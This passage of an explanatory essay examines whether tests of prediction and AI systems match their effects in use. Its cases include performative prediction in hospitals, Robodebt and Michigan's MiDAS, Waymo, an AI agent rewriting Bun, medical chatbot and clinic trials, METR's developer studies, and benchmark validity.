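Another common check is *calibration*, which means that predicted percentages match what happens. For example, 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted survival of 30% do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before a hospital starts using it stays perfectly calibrated afterwards only if using it doesn't change survival in any group, either because the treatment stays the same or because it makes no difference.

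In the invented example, the 30% prediction is wrong in both new situations, because 10% survive in one and 55% in the other. The hospital could learn a lot from the direction of the error. But if it retrained the model after withdrawing treatment, the new version would correctly predict 10% survival. It would be calibrated and more accurate than the original, and the harm would no longer show up in its test results. The theory of performative prediction describes this kind of stable but undesirable prediction.

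The argument is mathematical and was tested only on simulated patients. In the simulations, harmful models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and some of them gained more than 0.1 in AUC. However, the proof doesn't cover hospitals that already treated some patients and not others, as most do. It also can't show how often hospitals withdraw treatment that works. Doctors do use some scores to decide whom not to treat. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that wouldn't help them. If the treatment is futile for those patients, withdrawing it causes no deaths, but predicting who will die can't show whether the treatment is futile.

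A milder form of the problem affects the tests of the second version of Epic's tool. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, the patient may then be counted as having sepsis and the alert as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the tool's measured accuracy. Sepsis rates didn't change when hospitals switched to the new version, which suggests that any such effect was small.

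To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives it to randomly chosen clinicians.

### Better predictions or more places

Even when a more accurate model would help people, spending the same money on something else might help them more. Raji and colleagues cite Perdomo (2024) and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025 and 2026), who found that expanding access to a programme does more for people's welfare than improving the predictions used to decide who gets in.

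Simple arithmetic shows when this is likely to be true. Suppose a school has n counselling places, a share p of the students it selects would otherwise drop out, and counselling saves a share e of those. Then

dropouts prevented = n × p × e

A better model raises p by some amount Δp, which prevents n × Δp × e more dropouts. Adding Δn places prevents Δn × p′ × e more, where p′ is the share of the newly admitted students who would otherwise drop out. This share is usually lower than p, because the school has already picked the students who seemed most at risk. Adding places is better when

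Δn × p′ > n × Δp

The effect of counselling, e, cancels out, as long as it is the same for everyone.

Suppose a school has 100 counselling places, half of the students it selects would otherwise drop out, and counselling keeps one in five of those from leaving (the numbers are again invented). Counselling then prevents 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 dropouts. A model that raised the share of likely dropouts among the selected students from 50% to 60% would prevent 12. If 40% of the next students in line would drop out, the school could also prevent 12 by adding 25 places. At $1,000 a place, the better model is worth buying only if it costs less than $25,000.

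The answer depends on the size of the programme. If a whole state had 10,000 places and the same percentages, the better model would be worth 2,500 places, or $2.5 million, and it might cost little more to build than one for a single school. Prediction also stops helping once there is room for every student, while a hospital that can't hire more nurses this year may be able to expand only by using its current nurses' time better.

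The better predictions from the second version of Epic's sepsis model may have been very useful. When both versions were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second. At a hospital that kept the first version, staff would therefore have to check about twice as many patients to find the same number of cases.

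The school could also improve the counselling. If the counselling saved two in five students instead of one in five, the school would prevent 20 dropouts with its existing 100 places and model, as many as it would with a perfect predictor and the old counselling.

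## Whether removing people from the process removes the error

Judges override risk scores and busy nurses miss alerts, so testing the software alone can't predict the result. One response is to remove the people. In the notation of the hospital alert, a system that acts on its own assessment makes the decision D the same as the assessment Ŷ, regardless of anyone's habits or workload. It might then be reasonable to judge the system as automation, by comparing its performance with that of the person it replaced. This works for some tasks, but in others people still do part of the work and the designers no longer account for them.

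### The work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer handles normal operation and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is then left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, which are often the hardest part of the job.

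Automation also gives the operator less practice at controlling the plant by hand. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may handle an emergency like a beginner. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do that.

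Watching for rare faults is hard too, as the Uber and Tesla crashes showed. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep watch for more than about half an hour. If a company installed a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, the operator can't check its decisions in time.

Bainbridge recommends that a plant shut down automatically when something goes wrong, if stopping it is simple and cheap. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, and she argues against building the plant if such a response is impossible and the damage would be unacceptable. Systems that can't just stop, such as an aircraft in flight, are more difficult. She argues mostly from how skills and memory work, with support from small experiments, and doesn't estimate how often automation's problems outweigh its benefits.

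### What Robodebt automated

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages. It used a fixed rule rather than machine learning, and Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* points out that it wasn't an AI system. But its designers did try to remove officials from the task.

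The overview of the final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reproduced in the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the older process. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with what their employers had told the tax office. It picked out the files with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the person. If that didn't explain the gap, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records, and only then might the department claim a debt.

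The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) lists what the new system did instead:

1. Take the person's wages for the year from tax office records.
2. Divide them evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. Work out how far this average exceeded the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. Invite the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported.
5. If they didn't prove it, demand repayment.

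Officers used to have to establish that somebody owed money, but now the recipient had to show that they didn't, and could also face a 10% penalty. The reviews went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

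The software replaced only part of the officers' work. It compared two sets of records, formerly the first step of an investigation, and left the rest to recipients, who had no power to make an employer hand over pay records.

### A false debt, step by step

Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. Suppose somebody earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting no income.

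The size of the apparent debt depends on how quickly benefits fall as income rises. Write b(y) for the benefit due to someone who earns y in a fortnight. Then

apparent debt = fortnights on benefits × (b(reported income) − b(average income))

Suppose the full benefit is $600 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. (These figures are invented.) Then b(0) is $600 and b(1,000) is $200.

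| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 | $26,000 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $600 | $7,800 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not on benefits | $200 | $2,600 |

The department would claim 13 × $400 = $5,200, or $5,720 with the penalty, from someone who owed nothing.

The averaged income is right for the year but wrong by $1,000 in every fortnight, so an auditor who compared yearly totals would find no error. The result also depended on how the employer had filled in a form, because the software often averaged over whatever period of work the employer had given. An employer who entered the true dates would have prevented this debt, but employers only had to state the financial year. According to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who wrote a report for the royal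 commission, students were especially likely to have uneven incomes because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the system's rules in 2017 and was satisfied that it raised accurate debts based on the available information. In other words, the software did what its rules required with the data it had, as in the example above. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

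### Scale, cost and blame

After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers had reviewed in a year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money she says he didn't owe.

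The government had expected the scheme and some related measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the royal commission found that the scheme cost A$971 million to run and wind back, with a net cost of A$565 million, so it saved only about A$406 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports a further A$475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two court settlements.

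Savings were poor partly because officials had extrapolated from an unusual sample. The 20,000 files that officers reviewed each year were the most suspicious and probably already accounted for most of the money. The department then planned to review 866,857 cases from three years, about 14 times as many per year, as though the rest would be just as productive.

The missing officers don't explain all of this. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff did the work but still relied on the tax office figures to claim a debt when nobody replied. Keeping people in the process therefore didn't correct the rule. An automated system with a record of each fortnight's pay wouldn't have needed to average.

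Some officials also understood the problem. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In 2021 the Federal Court saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the system was unlawful. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was on its way to cabinet in 2015. A better description of the system would have helped people who misunderstood it but wouldn't have stopped anyone from hiding what it did.

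The royal commission still put much of the blame on automation. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". That seems right about the scale of the harm, since officers reviewing 20,000 files a year couldn't have made false claims against hundreds of thousands of people so quickly.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

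In late 2013, Michigan launched a $47 million computer system, MiDAS, to process unemployment claims and identify fraud. It was designed to run without human intervention, according to a state report cited in FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). Over about the next two years, it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later checked some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which is a precision of 7% in the terms used for the hospital alert.

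That figure covers only cases in which the computer system had made the determination, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports on a later review of about 28,000 cases, in which the agency had so far reversed 47.5% of the findings it had checked that year. Staff had probably played some part in deciding these later cases. If so, their involvement may have prevented many false accusations, but nearly half of the findings checked were still wrong.

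Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's figure of a 92% error rate, which is based on only 8% of appeals upholding the finding of fraud. Innocent people are more likely to appeal, so that figure can't show how often the system was wrong overall.

One cause of the errors was bad data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records showing that the agency had trouble importing information into MiDAS, so the system often flagged people without all the data it needed to identify fraud. If staff had investigated a random 100 of the computer's findings in the first month, about 93 would have been wrong. Such a model-level test could have stopped the system, but Michigan ran it for nearly two years. MiDAS is therefore a poor argument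 against testing software in isolation, though someone would still have had to investigate those 100 cases, which was the work the state had hoped to avoid.

It was hard for the people accused to do that work themselves. In 2014 the agency failed to give them proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that the auditor told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people.

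### Driverless taxis

By contrast, the record of Waymo's driverless taxis suggests that removing the human driver can reduce crashes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

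This compares a machine with the people whose task it has taken over, as the automation description recommends. It also tests the machine in use, because it counts injuries on real roads, where other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians react to the cars however they like. A company would find it much harder to get a misleadingly low injury count over 270 million miles than a misleadingly good score for recognising pedestrians in old videos. For a task like this one, the two descriptions lead to nearly the same test.

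The figure is still an average over the roads and conditions the cars have driven in. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these events wouldn't appear in a count of injury crashes. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

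Human drivers understand that a row of patrol cars across the road means it is closed, without having learned a specific rule about it. The closure also fits Bainbridge's distinction between processes that can stop without serious consequences and those that can't. A driverless taxi that can't interpret a situation on a quiet street can often stop, but stopping on a freeway creates a new danger.

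California let the taxis keep operating on city streets, where they continued to give more than half a million rides a week. This was sensible. If their record on city streets holds, removing them because of what happened on freeways would mean more injuries, since human drivers would presumably cover many of the same miles.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Software companies now give AI agents whole tasks too. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic's Claude did the job in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

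The engineer can't have supervised it by reading everything. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day, without stopping to think, would get through about 317,000 lines in 11 days, or 59% of the original program. Bainbridge described this situation, in which the machine works too fast for anyone to check its decisions as it makes them.

But engineers can check this kind of work without reviewing each decision. The old program already exists, so they can give both versions the same input and compare the outputs. Abstraction works well here because the task is to keep the program's behaviour the same. Only the output matters, as with the two squaring functions at the start.

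Even so, such a comparison covers only the inputs that somebody thinks to try, and users may depend on behaviour that no test includes. Somebody will also have to repair the new version. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them. An engineer who has written little of a program will know less about it when it fails, but could also use an agent to repair it.

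### Checking, contesting and unwritten work

The four cases differ in ways that have little to do with how advanced the software was.

| | How people can find an error | Who can get it corrected | What the designers could easily leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Old payslips, if they still exist | The recipient, by proving the figures wrong | Asking employers what they paid and when |
| MiDAS | An investigation of each case | The accused, if notice arrives in time | Finding out whether a wrong claim was dishonest |
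| Waymo | Crashes, which are visible to others | Regulators, who can restrict where the cars go | Understanding what police and road crews want |
| Bun | Running the old and new programs side by side | Engineers, before or after release | Behaviour that users rely on and nobody tests |

A right of appeal isn't enough to correct a faulty system. Robodebt recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and its members set aside several debts because an average can't prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier for the department to ignore.

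Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people need to be able to veto or change a single automated decision without shutting down the whole system. For example, a plant operator might reject an instruction to replace a pump, or temporarily raise the pressure limit that triggered it. If people have to step in repeatedly, Herrmann thinks the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system. By that standard, the tribunal's repeated rulings should have led the department to change its rule. Besides a clear path to review, the royal commission wants departments to explain their automated decisions in plain language and to publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them.

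Unwritten work is harder to deal with, because designers usually start from the official description of a job. Herrmann (2026) says in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that everyday practice only partly follows managers' rules and depends heavily on conventions and informal conversation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises engineers for treating variation in how people work as a fault to control, when few of their own procedures and automated systems would work without it. The royal commission recommended consulting frontline staff while designing a programme. This would have helped with Robodebt, because compliance officers knew how they had previously resolved discrepancies. Consultation is less useful when people can't explain what they do. Most drivers, for example, would struggle to list every signal they respond to.

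### Replacing staff with agents

Both governments later brought people back. Robodebt's online system worked so badly that the department took on large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. Michigan's agency said employees would double-check MiDAS's findings starting in the autumn of 2015, and according to Bridge Michigan it later awarded a $78 million contract to replace the system. An estimate of savings that counts only the salaries removed leaves out costs like these.

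Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a way for companies to count some of them in advance. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, though the method isn't the bank's official policy. A company first checks that automating a role would bring a net benefit of at least 15%. It then scores the role from 0 to 1 on four risks, one of which is the loss of *tacit knowledge*, the judgement people gain from experience and can't fully write down:

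score = 0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM

Here κ is how much of the knowledge the company can put in writing, IR is how hard the loss would be to reverse, and CM is how critical the role is. At 0.70 or above, the company keeps the person. High scores on other risks can lead to a mixed arrangement, such as having an AI system do the work under human supervision.

Making a company ask these questions before it automates a role is useful, but the formula is lenient. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues' example of a senior role with five years of experience, a high degree of expert judgement and serious consequences for mistakes scores about 0.56. That is below the 0.70 threshold, so under the formula tacit knowledge would be no obstacle to automating the role. Even if nobody could write down any of the knowledge (κ = 0), a role would reach 0.70 only if IR and CM added up to at least 1. The weights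 come from a consensus within the lab, and the researchers tried the method on stylised roles instead of following companies that had replaced people. There is therefore no evidence yet that a score of 0.70 separates good replacements from bad ones.

The method also warns a company when automated steps account for 80% or more of the working time in a process. It cancels the warning if regulations require a person to be involved in at least one step. Bainbridge's argument suggests that this exception is a mistake, because the required person may have nothing to do but watch and may be out of practice when something goes wrong.

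## Whether test scores of language models predict results in users' hands

Most people who use a language model ask a question, read the reply and decide for themselves what to do, much as a judge does with a risk score. A court can try out a risk score on its own cases, but the makers of a general assistant can't test it in every use. They rely mainly on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A high score shows that a model can answer correctly when a tester asks, but users may ask differently or do something unexpected with the answer.

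### Medical advice for the public

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes the largest user study of language models helping the public with medical decisions. Researchers led by Andrew Bean gave 1,298 people written scenarios about someone falling ill and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to consult either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use.

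Working alone from the full scenarios, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no more often than people without a chatbot, as recounted in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). The models alone chose the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

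The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong replies. In the notation used for the hospital alert, a chatbot's user both supplies the data X and makes the decision D. Hospital software reads a patient's heart rate from the record even if nobody thinks it matters, but a chatbot's user has to know which symptoms to mention.

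The participants weren't ill. Someone in pain might describe it more fully than someone working from a paragraph of text, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The models also date from 2024. The result is still a serious warning because, as Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports, health authorities are considering chatbots as patients' first point of contact.

### The same model in Nairobi clinics

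Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, also used GPT-4o, but in a background tool called AI Consult rather than a chatbot. Whenever a clinician finishes a field in their notes, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the model checks the notes so far, so the clinician doesn't have to think of a question to ask. It then returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow means advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on, though the decision remains theirs.

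Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,579 visits to 15 clinics. (The paper's summary gives 39,849, which doesn't match the sizes of its two groups.) Half of the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random, got the AI tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used it. The first two columns below are calculated from the paper's percentage reductions and its figures for the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

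| Type of error | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, tool | Reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The last column comes from an introductory month, which the main results leave out. Clinicians had some training by then, but they often left red warnings unresolved. Whether or not they could see the model's ratings, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a problem that it rated red. Managers who shadowed the clinicians found that the software was often too slow, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, and told each clinician how often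 they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

The model was GPT-4o throughout, so a benchmark would have given it the same score before and after these changes. The monthly estimates are too imprecise to show exactly how much the changes added, and the study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the faster software.

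It is also unclear whether patients benefited. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The doctors on the panel judged only the written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more could have raised the ratings more than it improved care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

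Still, fewer errors in a working clinic is a much better result than the Oxford one, even though both studies included GPT-4o. Penda's users were trained clinicians who had already written down a decision when the model commented on it. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) complain in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that most medical AI instead presents doctors with ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement.

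### Software developers who expected to be faster

Programming looks like an easier case because the users are experts and can often tell whether the code works. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI features cut the time spent on a set task by about 21% in a trial with 96 Google engineers.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tried something closer to ordinary work. They are researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers, who had on average five years' experience with the projects they were working on, and asked each for a list of real tasks that needed doing. For each of the 246 tasks, chance then decided whether the developer could use AI. The researchers measured

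S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time.

| | S |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

In a study by Becker and colleagues, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them time. They were free to ignore the AI on any task, so it shouldn't have slowed them down if they had known when it would help. The researchers warned that the result applied to experienced people working on large, familiar projects with strict standards, and that later models might well speed up the same developers.

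That trial is now out of date because its developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers (METR, 2026). The ten who had also been in the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were about 4% faster. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and METR thinks both are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason.

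In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 65. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 5% instead of 35%.

Asking people isn't a good substitute. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold gain in speed. But METR warns that people find such questions hard to answer accurately, as the developers in the first trial did.

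### What models could do by late 2026

METR also measures models working alone. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

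That is an enormous advance on the models in the Oxford, Nairobi and first developer studies. The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that treating the human completion times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from roughly 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

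The 27-hour figure also applies only to work that testers can easily check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't judge any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test is therefore a closer match for a user who wants a working program than for one who wants good judgement.

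### Newer models with real users

Hua and colleagues studied one of the weak points in the Oxford conversations, the vague first message. Doctors learn a great deal by asking questions. In a 1975 study that Hua's team cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. In July 2026, Hua's team sent scripted messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One script began with a misspelled complaint about throwing up and "maybe" food poisoning, and only later mentioned that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin shot, which can be fatal.

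In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, all three models did this, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medication. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first, the number fell from 9 to 0, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. The test involved no real patients, and with only four scripts, each run once per model, it demonstrates the problem but doesn't measure how often models fail.

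In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) at Google had 802 American adults prepare for a doctor's appointment with either a plain chatbot or an agent that followed a structured series of steps. Both ran on the same language model, but clinicians and users each rated the structured agent significantly higher. The two sets of ratings weren't significantly correlated, so a developer who asked only the clinicians would have learned little about which conversations users found helpful.

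In another Google study, a chatbot took medical histories from 98 clinic patients while doctors watched. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or supplemented as many as six. This result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group.

None of these three studies can show whether the gap that the Oxford researchers found has narrowed. Showing that would require testing people with a 2026 model, people without one, and the model alone on the same cases. Better models probably ask better questions, but Hua and colleagues' results suggest that they don't always do so unprompted.

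The evidence of a change is better in software development. The developers in both METR trials went from being slower with AI to probably being faster. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

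There may be a large gap between models' benchmark results and their performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because they depend on converting general benchmark scores to hours, but even a gap a tenth as large would matter to a manager planning a project.

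A developer's speed also differs from a team's. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, the number of bugs and the rate of incidents all grew several times faster. The records don't come from a randomised trial, so something other than AI may have contributed. But a test that measures only how long a developer takes to finish would miss the added review time, bugs and incidents.

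### Scoring the person and the model together

One proposed remedy is to change what gets a score. The economists Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson call for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly, as *UpBench* (2025) recounts. A full version might go like this:

1. Choose people who would really use the model, and tasks they would bring to it.
2. Assign them by chance to work with the model or with their usual tools.
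3. Give the same tasks to the model alone.
4. Score all the final answers by the same rule, without telling the graders where each came from.
5. Compare the three scores.

An ordinary benchmark measures only how well the model scores alone. It doesn't measure how much better people do with the model than without it, or how far they fall short of the model's own score. In the Oxford trial, people using the model did no better than people without it, and they scored over 60 percentage points lower than the model alone.

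J can also be higher than either of the others. On the coding benchmark *CentaurEval* (2025), software engineers working alone solved 20% of the tasks, the AI alone solved none, and the two together solved 30%. But its makers deliberately chose tasks that AI could hardly do alone, so part of this result follows from that choice. Newer models might solve many of these tasks alone.

The choice of people matters just as much. *GIM* (2026) puts the joint scores of 195 people and the models they used on the same scale as scores for models alone. Its researchers first dropped participants who misunderstood the task, gave one-word answers or recorded no answers. That is reasonable for measuring what a cooperative person can do with a model, but a company's customers will include people who misunderstand or give up.

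### Checking that a benchmark measures what it names

The other remedy is to keep benchmarks and improve their *construct validity*, the degree to which a test score is evidence about the quality the test is named after, such as reasoning. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review with the same lead author as the Oxford trial, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks. Nearly half of the benchmarks' definitions of what they measured were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

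Bean and colleagues recommend eight checks, which they try out on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems:

| Check | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the quality | It names informal reasoning, tested through arithmetic word problems |
| Measure nothing else | The problems also need calculation. Its makers gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark doesn't include one |
| Use representative questions | The questions are varied, but there are no rewordings to catch models that depend on phrasing |
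| Admit the limits of reused material | Its makers wrote new questions |
| Prepare for leaks into training data | It has no secret reserve of questions, and models do markedly worse on new ones of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Its makers report repeated runs and how much the scores varied |
| Study the errors | Its makers didn't, but later researchers did |
| Justify the link to the quality | Its makers explain how it improves on older maths sets, but not how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general |

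They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but that people should be more careful about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

Researchers can also check validity by comparing benchmarks. If several benchmarks are meant to measure mathematical reasoning, models that score higher on one should tend to score higher on the others (*convergent validity*). Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for a different ability (*discriminant validity*). Otherwise, the benchmarks may all be measuring something more general. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out both conditions.

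These checks would prevent much overclaiming, but they can't replace a test with users. A medical exam could pass all eight as a test of medical knowledge, and the models in the Oxford trial did have that knowledge. But it would be a mistake to take the score as evidence that members of the public will get good advice. That claim requires *predictive validity*, meaning that benchmark scores predict later performance, and researchers can establish this only by measuring the later performance.

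### Trials that end after the model is obsolete

Developers can fairly reply that trials with people are too slow. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the Oxford results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Penda's researchers note that better models became available after their study. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold during a one-year trial. Benchmarks remain useful for deciding which models are worth a trial. A benchmark takes hours and can compare dozens of models, and a model that fails a sound test of medical knowledge is unlikely to help patients.

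Some of a trial's findings still apply after the model is replaced, though. People will probably still leave out symptoms they don't know are important, and clinicians will still ignore warnings that arrive too late. Penda built its tool so that engineers can swap in another model without redesigning the rest. A clinic network with such a tool could keep randomly assigning it to some clinicians and compare error rates each time the model changes, instead of starting a new study from scratch.

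METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, and others in which every developer gets a fixed task. But during its second trial, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and faster experiments alone won't solve that problem. Researchers can still compare two versions of an assistant, as Tan and colleagues did. This shows which version is better, but not how either compares with no assistant.

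## Who decides what to evaluate, and when not to build

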